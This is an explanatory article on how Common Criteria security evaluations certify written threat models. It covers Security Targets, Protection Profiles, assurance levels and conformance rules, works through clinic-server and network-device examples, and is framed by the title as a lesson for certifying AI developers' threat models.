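# Common Criteria: how written threat models are certified by third parties, and what this teaches for AI

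## What a Common Criteria evaluation is and who takes part

The Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation (Common Criteria, or CC) is an international standard for describing the security of an IT product and checking whether the product matches that description. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes it as ISO/IEC 15408. Schemes in 18 countries issue certificates for smart-card chips, firewalls, operating systems, office printers and other products. Another 18 countries recognize those certificates but don't issue their own.

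An evaluation begins with a document in which the developer normally names the threats the product should counter, the rules it must enforce and the conditions the developer assumes about the product's surroundings. An independent laboratory examines the document and the product, and a certification body, often a government agency, reviews the laboratory's work and publishes the result. AI developers now write threat models too, which raises the question of whether third parties could certify them. Governments have overseen something close to this under the Common Criteria since the late 1990s, so there is a long record to consult.

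### The product and its documents

The CC calls the thing under evaluation the target of evaluation (TOE). Part 1 of the standard, Common Criteria (2022), defines the TOE as a set of software, firmware or hardware, possibly with its guidance, and does not require it to match a product that customers can buy. It may be a whole mobile device, only the cryptographic co-processor inside a chip, or a database application without its usual client software. Everything outside the TOE, including the rest of the same product, is its operational environment. Under the standard, nobody should misrepresent the evaluation of part of a product as an evaluation of the whole.

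The TOE also has a version and a configuration. An operating system, for example, allows many combinations of settings, some of which would break the security requirements. The guidance for the TOE may therefore permit only one configuration, or a few whose differences don't matter for security. If a buyer turns on an option that the guidance excludes, the evaluation doesn't cover the resulting configuration.

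For each product, the developer writes a Security Target (ST) that sets out the boundary of the TOE, the security problem (threats, policies and assumptions), the objectives that address it, and the detailed requirements that follow from those objectives. A Protection Profile (PP) is a similar document for a type of product, such as network devices or disk encryption, and does not refer to any one implementation. Buyers can write a PP to state in advance what they want. Working groups of buyers, developers, evaluators and academics can also write one. A developer may then claim in the ST that the product conforms to the PP.

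The requirements come from two catalogues. A security functional requirement (SFR) is something the product must do. Part 2 of the standard supplies SFRs as templates with blanks. For example, one template requires the product to detect a certain number of failed login attempts, and the ST's author fills in the number. A security assurance requirement (SAR), from Part 3, is work that people must do to justify confidence in those functions. The developer may have to provide a design description, and the evaluator may have to search for vulnerabilities. The CC thus separates what a product does from how thoroughly it was examined, though a one-line certificate entry makes the two easy to confuse.

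### One evaluation from start to finish

An entry in *Current certifications*, a list published by the Swedish technology firm Combitech, illustrates the roles. The product is the SPNP Information Exchange Gateway 1.0.1, which controls what passes between networks. Saab AB is both the developer and the sponsor, the party that requests and pays for the evaluation. The laboratory is Combitech's own. The assurance level is EAL4 with one addition, and the Protection Profile is listed as "None". Saab therefore had no outside list of threats to adopt and had to set its own, as Kyocera did for a family of office printers in the entry above.

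The developer first writes the Security Target (ST), which defines the boundary of what is evaluated, the threats and the depth of scrutiny, and so determines most of the laboratory's later work. The sponsor contracts with a laboratory approved by the scheme and registers the project with the certification body. Evaluators examine the ST before the product because they could not reliably test the product against a contradictory ST.

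Next the developer hands over evidence, and the amount depends on the level. For EAL4, Part 5 of Common Criteria (2022) requires a complete specification of the interfaces, a description of the security architecture, a modular design, and the source code or its equivalent for all the security functions. The developer also supplies user guides, test results, and records of how it controls versions, protects its development site and delivers the product to customers.

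For each assurance requirement, the evaluators follow a companion standard, the Common Evaluation Methodology (CEM, ISO/IEC 18045). Its CC:2022 version, Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), is 471 pages long. The evaluators compare the documents with one another, repeat a sample of the developer's tests, run their own tests and try to break into the product. When they find a problem, they write an observation report, and the developer responds with a corrected document, a better argument or a change to the product. This may take many rounds. The product may therefore change during the evaluation, and the certificate covers only the final version.

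The laboratory then collects its verdicts in an evaluation technical report, which it sends to the certification body. Certifiers review the report, question the evaluators and issue the certificate if the answers satisfy them. The technical report normally stays confidential. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products*, two public documents must accompany every certificate, the Security Target and a certification report with information about the evaluation and secure use of the product.

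The last participant is the buyer, whom the standard calls the "risk owner." The declared purpose of the process is to meet risk owners' needs, but in an evaluation like Saab's they don't commission the work or choose the threats. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security describes certification as neither an endorsement nor a warranty, and whoever runs the product must still judge whether it suits the site.

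### What the seven levels measure

Part 5 defines seven packages of assurance requirements, called evaluation assurance levels (EALs), and each level requires more than the one below it. Sponsors usually choose one of these packages rather than picking requirements one at a time.

| Level | Official name | Main additions | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Independent tests; search for publicly known vulnerabilities | No strength named |
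| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Full Security Target; design information; developer's test results; vulnerability analysis | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Wider test coverage; controls on the development environment | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Modular design; source code or equivalent | Enhanced-Basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Semi-formal design descriptions; more structured architecture | Moderate |
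| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | Formal model of selected security policies; layered, simpler design | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Formal design representations; evaluators confirm all the developer's test results | High |

A sponsor may add requirements to a level but may not remove any. Saab's addition is basic flaw remediation, which covers the developer's procedures for handling defects. Higher levels also cost more. Common Criteria describes EAL2 as requiring no more effort from a developer than good commercial practice, and EAL4 as the highest level at which retrofitting an existing product line is likely to be economical. EAL7 suits only products whose security functions are narrow enough for extensive formal analysis. EAL1 is unusual because its Security Target need not contain any threats, and the developer may simply list the required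 functions.

An EAL sets what the developer has to show and how closely the evaluators look, but only for what the Security Target claims. No level in the table requires security functions such as encryption, access control or an audit log. Suppose one vendor has a firewall evaluated at EAL4, claims only that it filters traffic, and assumes that attackers can never reach the network from which administrators manage it. A rival has its firewall evaluated at EAL2 and claims that it also withstands attacks on the management interface. The first firewall has had more scrutiny, but the second may well be the better purchase for a company that cannot isolate its management network.

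The level does indicate something about strength, since the attacker in the last column grows more capable as the level rises. Evaluators at EAL6 must consider attacks that would be out of scope at EAL2. But they still judge the outcome against the claims and assumptions in the ST. In the introduction to the newest edition of Part 1, ISO (2026) warns that the fact that a product was evaluated is meaningful only in the context of the properties and methods involved, and that a poor choice of either can produce "meaningless evaluation results".

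### How the choice of threats moved

In 1983 the US Department of Defense issued an earlier scheme, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, called the Orange Book after the color of its cover. It sorted computer systems into classes, from D at the bottom through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1 at the top. Each class tied a fixed set of functions to a fixed amount of assurance. Class C2 required individual logins and an audit trail. B1 added labels that kept classified files from users without the right clearance, and A1 required formal verification of the design.

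Under the Orange Book, a vendor did not have to describe the threats to its product, because the Department of Defense had in effect already chosen them. The Department was mainly concerned with the disclosure of classified information on computers that many people shared, so the Orange Book's classes did not suit products that faced other threats, such as payment cards, very well.

France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom took a different approach in the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), finalized in 1991. Under ITSEC, the sponsor wrote a security target with threats and functions of its own choosing, and separately picked an assurance level from E1 to E6. Almost any product could now be evaluated, but the party paying for the evaluation also decided what the product had to withstand.

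The first version of the CC, in 1996, combined these criteria with a third set from Canada. The Security Target and the separate scale of assurance came from the European criteria. The Protection Profile came from American work on a successor to the Orange Book, and it let buyers again define the threats for a whole class of products. Under the CC, a developer can therefore choose the threats alone in a Security Target, as Saab did, or a government can write a Protection Profile and buy only products that conform to it. Both routes lead to a Common Criteria certificate, and the assurance level alone does not show which one a product took.

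### The current version, the recognition arrangement and the EU scheme

New evaluations use CC:2022, which was published in five parts in November 2022 and replaced version 3.1. The CCRA's *Transition Policy to CC:2022 and CEM:2022* (2023) closed version 3.1 to most new certifications after 30 June 2024. Products that claimed exact conformance to a profile, meaning the evaluation may not go beyond the profile's scope, had until 31 December 2025. A Security Target under CC:2022 may still use a version 3.1 profile until the end of 2027.

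The change has taken a lot of work. In March 2026 the standard's users' forum told the responsible ISO working group that forum members had to consult 263 pages of errata and interpretations alongside the text, and it pressed for revised editions (CCUF, 2026). That May, ISO (2026) published a fifth edition of Part 1, which mainly made corrections and tidied the terminology. The governments behind the CC issue their own text of the criteria, so a new ISO edition does not by itself change what their schemes require.

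Those governments belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), under which members recognize each other's certificates. Authorizing members issue certificates, while consuming members only agree to recognize them. The Common Criteria Portal's *Members of the CCRA* lists 18 of each. A 2014 reform set a low limit on the assurance level that members must recognize. According to the Portal's *Certified Products*, the limit is EAL2, or EAL4 for products that conform to a collaborative Protection Profile, which is written by an international technical community. An EAL4 certificate without such a profile is therefore recognized abroad only as EAL2.

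Membership has grown, but not every government still issues certificates. The United Kingdom, one of the founders, became a consuming member in 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre said in a notice in the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events* that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant and that British developers showed little demand for certification.

The dataset of sec-certs, an open-source tool that gathers certification documents, held 6,788 certificates on 24 August 2026, counting current and archived ones together. Fewer are in force, because under the CCRA certificates move to an archive after five years unless someone extends them.

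The European Union now has its own scheme based on the Common Criteria. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) set up the European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme (EUCC), which began to apply on 27 February 2025 and has been replacing national schemes in the EU. According to TrustCB's *EUCC and CCv3.1 FAQ*, the Dutch scheme stopped taking applications by that date and could issue its last certificates a year later. The division of labor between laboratory and certification body is unchanged. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", tied to the CC's requirements for vulnerability assessment instead of the seven EALs. Certified products remain subject to monitoring, vulnerability management and disclosure procedures while their certificates are valid.

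## Writing threats, policies and assumptions for a product

The threats, organizational security policies and assumptions in a Security Target or Protection Profile form the security problem definition (SPD). Part 1 of the Common Criteria treats the SPD as "axiomatic", meaning that the standard does not cover how an author arrives at it. Evaluators check the SPD's form and whether the rest of the document follows from it, but not whether it reflects anyone's actual needs. An author who overlooks an important threat can therefore do every later step correctly and still write a specification for the wrong problem.

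The standard specifies what an entry must contain but leaves the method of finding entries to the author. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) give advice on method separately. Their *Guide for the production of Protection Profiles and Security Targets* (2008), a draft of the guide's second edition, sets out a full working procedure. The third edition, *Guidance for the production of protection profiles and security targets* (2017), keeps nearly the same headings for this stage. Both predate CC:2022, which has the same three kinds of entry. In the 2008 draft, ISO/IEC calls the SPD probably the most important part of the document and the most dangerous one to delegate to outside contractors.

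### The boundary and the assets

Before writing any entries, the author collects what people already know about the security need. This information may come from a risk assessment, laws, contracts, management rules and settled design decisions. ISO/IEC recommends sorting it into attacks the product must counter, features it must have and features it does not need. These groups later become the threats, policies and assumptions.

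A risk assessment is the best starting point for a security problem definition (SPD) because it shows which losses matter and which are tolerable. If one control later proves too expensive, designers can replace it with another that keeps the overall risk acceptable. Other starting points are weaker. A company may want a certificate for marketing, or may require every product it buys to have passed an evaluation, whatever the product does. The author then has to find a reason to put in the SPD, and ISO/IEC notes that whoever made the decision may be reluctant to admit the real reason.

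Customers' statements of need also tend to have gaps. ISO/IEC says the usual faults include missing threats, no description of where the product will run, undefined words such as "secure", and solutions given without the reason for choosing them.

The author next draws the boundary of the product. The Common Criteria requires a physical scope, which lists the hardware, software, firmware and guidance, and a logical scope, which describes the security features. Together they must leave no doubt about whether a given part or feature is inside. The boundary comes early because requirements apply to what is inside it, while assumptions can only concern what is outside. If the developer later moves a login function from the product to a separate server, a policy that the product had to enforce may become an assumption about the server.

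Practical constraints can also move the boundary. If a developer cannot obtain the source code or design documents for another company's component, the author must place that component outside the boundary and add an objective that it works as intended. The evaluation then assumes that the component works correctly, even though it may be just as exposed to attack as the rest of the product.

Suppose a company sells a records server to clinics. Staff open patient records from their workstations over the clinic's network, and an administrator manages the accounts. The author puts the server's hardware, operating system and application inside the boundary, and leaves the workstations, the network and the building outside.

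The assets come next. ISO/IEC divides them into information, processes (the applications that transform data) and physical equipment, and advises authors to merge assets that face the same attacks with the same consequences. Many products need only two: the users' data, and the data on which the product's security functions depend, such as stored passwords, access rules and audit records. These two belong apart on the clinic server because an intruder who alters the access rules may open every patient's file, instead of damaging just one. More than six assets is probably too many for anything but a very complex product. The maker of an off-the-shelf product doesn't know what its customers will store, so it names types of asset instead of particular databases.

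### What a threat has to contain

In the Common Criteria, a threat is an adverse action that a threat agent performs on an asset. The action affects a property that gives the asset its value, such as the confidentiality of a patient record. The agent may be a person, a group, a computer process or an accident. An author can also describe the agent's expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation. One of the standard's examples is a paid hacker with substantial expertise and standard equipment who remotely copies confidential files from a company network.

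Since the standard doesn't specify how detailed the agents should be, ISO/IEC suggests a fixed list of five:

- attackers, who have no authorization;
- authorized users;
- privileged users, such as maintenance engineers, who can get around the normal rules;
- administrators, whose mistakes may let others in;
- owners and developers, who do harm through bad decisions about the design.

One person may belong to several of these groups at different times. The type of agent matters because it limits what the product can do. A product can refuse an outsider, but it cannot stop a privileged user from doing damage and can only keep records that let the owner hold that user to account. ISO/IEC proposes four broad categories of adverse action: improper access, improper transfer of access rights, denial of legitimate access, and actions that nobody can trace to a person.

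A poor entry for the clinic server would be "Hackers may exploit weak encryption." It names an agent, but not an asset or what the hackers would do to it. It also describes a flaw in one particular design, so it loses its meaning if the developer replaces the encryption, even though outsiders are just as interested in the records.

A better entry would be "An outsider connected to the clinic's network may read patient records in transit between the server and a workstation." It includes the agent, asset and action but does not mention encryption, so the designers can still choose the countermeasure.

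A reader can learn very little from an entry that satisfies the rule. ISO/IEC offers this model wording: "An unauthorised person may attempt to access and use TOE resources." It has the three parts, but it would apply to almost any computer.

The description of the threat agent must also match the depth of the evaluation. The Common Criteria gives the example of a document that is inconsistent because it names a very capable attacker but asks for little or no vulnerability analysis. An author who writes "well-funded criminal group" into a threat in effect commits the sponsor to more expensive laboratory work.

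### Methods for finding the threats

According to ISO/IEC, most authors use one of three techniques: threat trees, threat databases or unstructured reflection on the product.

A threat tree starts from a general description of harm and breaks it down into specific threats. For the clinic server, the root might be "someone harms the patient records". The first branches could be reading the records, altering them and blocking access to them. Reading divides into reading records in transit, on the running server and on a discarded disk. Reading on the running server divides again into guessing a password, misusing a valid account and exploiting a software fault. The author stops dividing a branch when it is concrete enough to serve as an entry in the SPD. The finished tree also shows why each threat was included.

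The technique comes from risk management and reliability engineering. The security specialist Bruce Schneier and Microsoft both promoted it for software, and Microsoft published example trees that developers can adapt. Microsoft also cautioned that people without security expertise may find it hard to build accurate and consistent trees. ISO/IEC values trees because they give confidence that nothing relevant is missing, but that confidence depends on whether the person building the tree thought of every branch at each level. If they miss a branch, such as the discarded disk, further work on the other branches won't reveal it.

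An author using a database picks the threats that match the product from a catalogue of generic ones. Most national certification schemes supply such material on request. The method covers many kinds of threat in consistent wording, but a catalogue may omit threats peculiar to an unusual product. It can also produce so many matches that the author chooses among them arbitrarily, perhaps without noticing. ISO/IEC advises against the third technique, unstructured reflection, because developers find it hard to see their own product as an outsider would, and attackers may be more inventive than they are.

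In its guide, ISO/IEC prefers trees where the problem and the product's surroundings are well defined. It considers a database more efficient for a vendor that knows little about where customers will install its product. These preferences come from practitioners' experience, and the guide cites no trial in which different teams applied the techniques to the same product.

Whatever the technique, the author then removes threats from the list. An operating system vendor may leave out viruses, assuming customers will buy separate antivirus software. An organization may tolerate a threat because the likely loss is small, or insure against it. ISO/IEC strongly recommends recording the removed threats, since a developer may otherwise drop a function without realizing it also protected against one of them. It also recommends a written rationale linking every entry to the original need. Both records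 would be very useful to an outsider checking whether the list is complete, but the standard requires neither, so a compliant document may omit them.

### Choosing between a threat, a policy and an assumption

Authors can often write the same concern in more than one form. One example is the risk that someone interferes with the administrator's connection to the clinic server.

Written as a threat, the entry might be, "An outsider may read or alter the administrator's session." The author then has to show what counters it. The countermeasure may be in the product, in its surroundings or in both, and the designers can compare the options.

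As a policy, it might read, "Administrators will connect only through the national health service's approved encryption protocol." The product must now support that protocol whether or not anyone is listening, and the author doesn't need to name an attacker. A policy suits cases where a law, a customer or management has already decided what is required, or where the organization has decided to guard against a threat that nobody is sure exists. ISO/IEC sees no value in turning a threat into a policy unless the policy adds information. A policy also gives designers less choice, because it fixes the control and may not state the risk, which another control could have reduced equally well.

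An assumption might read: "Administrators connect from a network that outsiders cannot reach." The product then does not need to protect administrators' sessions. Under the Common Criteria, evaluators take assumptions as true and do not test them, although they may object to one that is unrealistic for the type of product. The firewall vendor in the previous section relied on such an assumption, that the management network was isolated. An assumption usually takes a developer the least work of the three forms.

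The Common Criteria allows assumptions about premises, people and connections. For example, an author may assume that the server stands in a restricted room, that users have had training, or that the product has no link to an untrusted network. ISO/IEC found "connections" too narrow in practice and widened the group to any technical function outside the product, such as an assumption that ordinary users have no tools for adding new functions to the system. An author may never assume anything about the product's own behavior, since that is what the evaluation examines. ISO/IEC also offers a test for whether an assumption is necessary, which is to ask whether someone could successfully attack the product if the assumption were false.

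A statement's name and wording usually show whether the author has written it as a threat, a policy or an assumption. By convention, threat names begin with "T.", policy names with "P." and assumption names with "A." ISO/IEC recommends using "may" in threats, "will" in policies and plain statements of fact for assumptions.

An SPD does not need all three kinds of entry. A profile that only implements government rules may contain policies and no threats. ISO/IEC observed in 2008 that successful general-purpose profiles had named few or no threats, and warned that a long list might mean the author had unconsciously assumed one particular setting. A certified product may therefore have an SPD that people outside the scheme would not recognize as a threat model.

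### From an entry to a requirement

After the SPD, the author writes security objectives, which describe the solution in ordinary language. Some objectives apply to the product and others to its surroundings. The laboratory evaluates only whether the product meets its own objectives. Under the Common Criteria, evaluators assume that the customer has met the objectives for the surroundings.

An objective can counter a threat by making an attack impossible, by making it harder or less attractive, or by limiting the damage. The standard's examples of limiting damage include backups, prompt detection and insurance. So an attack may still sometimes succeed even when a Security Target claims that the product and its surroundings counter the threat.

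The author then traces the objectives back to the SPD under three rules:

1. Every objective must answer at least one entry.
2. Every entry must have at least one objective.
3. Objectives for the product may answer threats and policies but not assumptions, which concern only the surroundings.

A table is enough to show that these links exist, but the author must also explain why the linked objectives are sufficient together. For example, if a threat concerns both the network and the server's memory, an objective that protects only the network satisfies the tracing rules but leaves the threat to memory unaddressed. ISO/IEC suggests splitting such an entry into two, because it is easier to delete a surplus entry later than to notice a missing objective.

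Finally, the author translates each objective for the product into security functional requirements, using the standard's templates. The author can fill in blanks, choose from lists, repeat a template with different values or add detail. When a template depends on others, the author normally has to include those too, which makes it harder to forget a supporting function. Objectives for the surroundings are not translated this way, but the evaluation at every EAL covers the user guidance, which must pass these objectives on to the customer.

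The table traces four possible entries for the clinic server.

| Entry | Objective | Functional requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Threat: an outsider reads patient records in transit | Product: keep records confidential between server and workstation | Trusted channel (FTP_ITC.1) |
| Threat: an outsider guesses a staff member's password | Product: limit repeated login attempts | Authentication failure handling (FIA_AFL.1) |
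| | Surroundings: staff choose passwords that are hard to guess | None |
| Policy: staff will authenticate before opening any record | Product: authenticate each user first | User authentication (FIA_UAU family) |
| Assumption: the server stands in a locked room | Surroundings: the clinic controls who enters the room | None |

Protection against the password threat depends partly on the product and partly on how staff behave. The laboratory can confirm that the server locks an account after, say, five failed attempts, but not that a nurse in a particular clinic has chosen a good password. The overall conclusion in the Common Criteria is therefore conditional: if the product meets its requirements and its surroundings achieve their objectives, there is assurance that the problem *as defined* is solved.

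### The direct rationale form

Objectives for the product sometimes add little to the threats. ISO/IEC suggests that for a small SPD the author can write one objective per threat and reuse the threat's wording. A reader then gets through both "an outsider may read the records" and "the product must prevent outsiders from reading the records" before reaching anything specific.

The Common Criteria therefore allows a shorter form, called direct rationale. The author leaves out the objectives for the product and links the functional requirements directly to the threats and policies. Objectives for the surroundings stay, because no functional requirement could replace them. The standard recommends putting the explanation under each threat, so that a reader sees the threat and the response together.

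Direct rationale saves a step, but it also removes the plain-language summary of what the product achieves. The functional requirements are technical, and the standard describes them as the part of the document for experts. Authors who use direct rationale are therefore supposed to include a fuller description in ordinary language alongside the requirements. A Security Target that uses direct rationale can claim conformance only to Protection Profiles that also use it.

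### Four entries from the network device profile

The *collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices* (2025) uses direct rationale. It covers routers, switches, firewalls, VPN gateways and similar equipment. The Network Device international Technical Community (ND iTC) released the current version, 4.0, in November 2025. The profile's security problem definition (SPD) contains eight threats, one policy and twelve assumptions. Seven of the assumptions apply to every device, and the other five only to virtual devices or to devices with several components. The policy requires the device to show administrators a notice about conditions of use. This notice would hardly stop an attacker, which may be why the profile lists it as a policy.

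The profile also shows how the boundary affects the assumptions, requirements and testing. A virtual router is software that runs in a virtual machine on top of a hypervisor, the program that keeps virtual machines on one computer separate. The developer may leave the hypervisor outside the boundary and assume that it isolates the router from the other virtual machines. If the developer includes the hypervisor, it has to meet the relevant requirements. The laboratory then also has to test the router on each hypervisor the developer claims, unless the developer can argue that they are equivalent.

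The following table takes two of the threats and two of the assumptions to their end.

| Entry | What it leads to | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| T.UNAUTHORISED_ADMINISTRATOR_ACCESS | User identification and authentication (FIA_UIA_EXT.1); secure path for remote administration (FTP_TRP.1/Admin); handling of failed logins (FIA_AFL.1); requirements on roles, session locking and termination | Developer builds it, laboratory checks it |
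| T.UPDATE_COMPROMISE | Trusted update (FPT_TUD_EXT.1); management of updates (FMT_SMF.1 and, for manual updates, FMT_MOF.1/ManualUpdate) | Developer builds it, laboratory checks it |
| A.TRUSTED_ADMINISTRATOR | Objective for the surroundings: OE.TRUSTED_ADMIN | Customer |
| A.REGULAR_UPDATES | Objective for the surroundings: OE.UPDATES | Customer |

In the first threat, an attacker tries to gain administrator control of the device. The attacker may pose as the administrator, pose as the device so that the administrator connects to the wrong machine, replay a recorded session, or intercept and alter the traffic between the administrator and the device. Each requirement in the table addresses part of this threat. For example, login rules limit what anyone can do before authentication, and the secure path protects the session once it is open. The laboratory checks each requirement by following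 the evaluation activities in a separate ND iTC document, which is mandatory for products that claim conformance.

These requirements keep outsiders away from the administrator's controls but do not deal with an administrator who abuses them. ND iTC assigns malicious actions within an administrator's session to another threat, T.UNDETECTED_ACTIVITY. The requirements for that threat mostly concern audit records, which may reveal what happened but do not prevent it.

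The profile covers the rest by assuming that administrators can be trusted. It assumes they have suitable training, follow the guidance, choose strong passwords and have no malicious intent, and the device need not withstand an administrator who sets out to defeat its security. This assumption leads to an objective that administrators will apply the guidance in a trusted manner, but the profile derives no further requirements from that objective. The buyer has to make the assumption true through hiring, training and supervision.

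The objective includes a duty that its assumption omits. For devices that use digital certificates, the assumption is that administrators fully validate a certificate authority's certificate before loading it. The objective adds that they keep checking the certificates for revocation and remove any they can no longer trust. A customer who read only the list of assumptions would miss this duty.

A trusted administrator may have a great deal of power over a product. Juniper's *Configuring a Network Device Protection Profile Authorized Administrator*, for example, reserves the built-in root account for installation and initial configuration, then tells the customer to create an authorized administrator with all permissions. The corrections to CC:2022 note that the trust placed in administrators varies among profiles and Security Targets (Common Criteria, 2024), so a buyer has to check the assumption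 for each product.

The second threat and the second assumption both concern updates. Attackers may offer a doctored version of the device's software, so ND iTC requires the device to verify an update's source cryptographically. But a device that rejects every forgery is still vulnerable if nobody installs the genuine fixes. The profile assumes that an administrator regularly installs the updates the vendor releases for known vulnerabilities, and the corresponding objective repeats this almost word for word. The laboratory therefore examines how the device handles an update but cannot check whether a customer will apply one.

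Not all of the profile's entries follow ISO/IEC's advice. Seven of the eight threats begin with "threat agents" and don't indicate the attackers' skill or resources. One of them, T.UNTRUSTED_COMMUNICATION_CHANNELS, describes attacks on devices that lack standardized secure protocols, so the threat already includes its remedy. The assumption A.NO_THRU_TRAFFIC_PROTECTION concerns the product itself, although assumptions are supposed to concern only its surroundings. Under it, a generic network device gives no assurance about the protection of traffic that only passes through it. This is really a limit on the scope of the evaluation, and it matters to anyone buying a router, since most of the traffic a router handles is of that kind.

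## Fixing one threat list for a whole product type

Vendors that claim a Protection Profile (PP) have little choice about which threats to list, because they must all adopt the security problem defined in the profile.

Part 1 of the Common Criteria names three typical sponsors of a profile: a community of technical users seeking consensus, one or more developers who want a minimum baseline for their kind of product, and an organization, such as a government, specifying what it will buy. In the last case, the buyer has the profile itself evaluated before developers use it.

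The standard does not allow partial conformance, so a vendor that misses one mandatory requirement cannot claim the profile. Profile writers therefore have to avoid requirements that most vendors cannot meet, which gives even a buyer writing a profile some reason to ask vendors what they can achieve.

### How a collaborative profile comes about

Governments in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) wanted profiles that several countries could use for purchasing. These are called collaborative Protection Profiles (cPPs), and an international technical community (iTC) writes each one. Common Criteria's *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)* lists the members as vendors, test laboratories, CCRA nations and academia. *Updates from ICCC Include CCRA Revisions*, from the certification consultancy Corsec, also includes consultants and end users. The Common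 Criteria Users Forum (CCUF) lists communities for product types including application software, biometrics, databases, disk encryption and office printers.

The Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB) directs a community to form, and the CCRA's Management Committee must endorse it, according to Corsec's *Technical Communities*. The board first tried the procedure on USB storage devices, as Common Criteria's *International Technical Communities and Collaborative Protection Profiles* explains. The Common Criteria Portal announced the official process document in October 2023, after vendors had been using collaborative profiles for years.

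The community drafts the profile and a supporting document on how laboratories should check each requirement. The drafts go out for public review. The first product evaluation then serves as a trial of both. The national scheme that handles that evaluation certifies the profile and considers whether the supporting document follows the standard and its methodology. If the scheme reports no fault, everyone else may treat the supporting document as approved. Twice a year the CCDB also has a maintenance board examine selected supporting documents.

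Many later changes come from questions that arise in evaluations. The revision history in AppSW-iTC's *Collaborative Protection Profile for Application Software* (2025) lists an initial release in October 2014 and a second version two weeks later with more encryption options. The 2016 version clarified points raised with the US scheme, and the 2019 version incorporated that scheme's accumulated technical decisions. A draft of version 2.0 is dated June 2025. A community can also publish interpretations between versions. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which runs the German scheme, mentions a set of interpretations for network devices in its *Collaborative Protection Profiles*.

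### What a vendor may change

A profile's authors choose how closely a Security Target must follow it. The standard offers three types of conformance: exact, strict and demonstrable.

| | Exact | Strict | Demonstrable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a threat or policy | Only one that the profile attaches to an optional requirement | Yes | Yes |
| Drop a threat or policy | No | No | Only by replacing it with an equivalent or more demanding statement |
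| Add an assumption | Only one that the profile attaches to an optional requirement | Only if it does not take over a threat or policy the product was meant to handle | Only if it does not weaken the profile's security problem |
| Drop an assumption | No | Only if the product takes over the task | Yes, if the result demands no more of the surroundings |
| Reword an entry | No | No | Yes, with a written rationale |

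Under both strict and demonstrable conformance, the product must do at least as much as the profile requires, and it may not rely on its surroundings for more than the profile does. A vendor may therefore make its own task harder or the customer's easier, but it may not make its own task easier or the customer's harder.

Suppose a health ministry writes a profile for clinic records servers like the one in the previous section. The profile's threats include an outsider reading records in transit, and one of its assumptions is that the server stands in a locked room. A vendor has built a server that resists physical tampering, so it does not need the locked room.

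Under strict conformance, the vendor may drop the assumption if the vendor makes the customer's objective of controlling the room an objective for the product. The laboratory then evaluates that objective. The vendor may also add a threat, such as theft of a backup disk. But it may not add an assumption that outsiders cannot reach the clinic's network, because this would remove the threat to records in transit without the product countering it. Under demonstrable conformance, the vendor could also merge or rephrase the ministry's threats if it justified the result as equivalent or more restrictive.

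Under exact conformance, the vendor must copy the ministry's security problem unchanged. The assumption of a locked room stays in the Security Target although this server doesn't need it, and the vendor gets no credit in the certificate for the tamper resistance. Buyers can compare products line by line, but a better product may look the same as an ordinary one.

Exact conformance is the newest of the three. CCDB first issued *CC and CEM addenda* in 2017, with the US scheme as technical editor. The 2021 version traces exact conformance to the CCRA's rule that a certificate claiming a collaborative profile may cover only what that profile and its supporting documents contain. Vendors can no longer add or change requirements at their own discretion, so the Security Target contains only requirements that the profile's authors agreed to.

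Products of one type still differ, so the addenda also introduced two kinds of choice within a profile. A profile may contain optional requirements, some of which become compulsory if the product has the relevant function. It may also contain requirements that depend on a vendor's selections. For example, a vendor that selects the IPsec protocol for its secure channel must also include the profile's detailed IPsec requirements.

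Exact conformance also limits how profiles combine. A Security Target may claim two exact profiles together only if each lists the other as allowed, and no profile may build on an exact one. With strict or demonstrable conformance, a profile can build on others. For example, a profile for a whole smart card can build on one for the chip and one for the operating system, and profiles for payment cards or passports can then build on the smart card profile.

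### Why the United States gave up assurance levels

The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) runs the US scheme. *EAL Certification is Dead*, by the security vendor Forum Systems, reports that NIAP moved from evaluation assurance levels (EALs) to Protection Profiles in October 2009. According to Forum Systems, vendors had typically limited the evaluation to a narrow part of a product to finish faster, then advertised a high assurance level without mentioning the limit. NIAP concluded that the levels gave a false sense of security.

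The change took several years. Black Box, an equipment supplier, writes that in 2013 NIAP stopped accepting evaluations based on assurance levels and wanted results that were "achievable, repeatable, testable". It adds that vendors of similar products had each chosen their own requirements, which made the products very difficult to compare. Both companies have a commercial interest in certification, but their complaint matches how the assurance levels worked.

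Under the new policy, the profile sets both the functions and the tests. NIAP (2023) says its customers, mainly military, intelligence and other federal users, specify these requirements through profiles. Vendors, laboratories and academic experts also take part in its network.

A vendor could still have claimed a profile for one part of a product and left out another, a gap that NIAP's Policy Letter 12 addresses. As the evaluation laboratory atsec explains, NIAP requires exact conformance to its approved profiles and now expects vendors to claim every profile that applies to a product's core functions. This can include modules, which extend a profile to cover features that only some products of the type have. If a product has wireless networking, NIAP may ask why the vendor has not claimed the module for wireless clients. NIAP therefore has some control over which parts of a product are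 evaluated, as well as which threats are considered.

### The 2014 arrangement and its critics

The other CCRA members moved in the same direction. Their management committee agreed on a vision statement at a meeting in Paris on 17 September 2012. Common Criteria's *CCRA Vision Statement* explains that members increasingly wanted government agencies, vendors and laboratories to work together on profiles that several nations could use in purchasing.

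Members ratified the new arrangement on 8 September 2014, according to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*. Under the previous one, from May 2000, they recognized each other's certificates up to EAL4, regardless of who chose the threats. Now they recognize certificates up to EAL4 only for products that conform to a collaborative profile, and up to EAL2 for the rest. Corsec notes that beyond these limits, a certificate counts only in the country that issued it unless other countries choose to accept it. Vendors that want deeper evaluations recognized abroad therefore have a reason to use the shared list, even where no government requires it.

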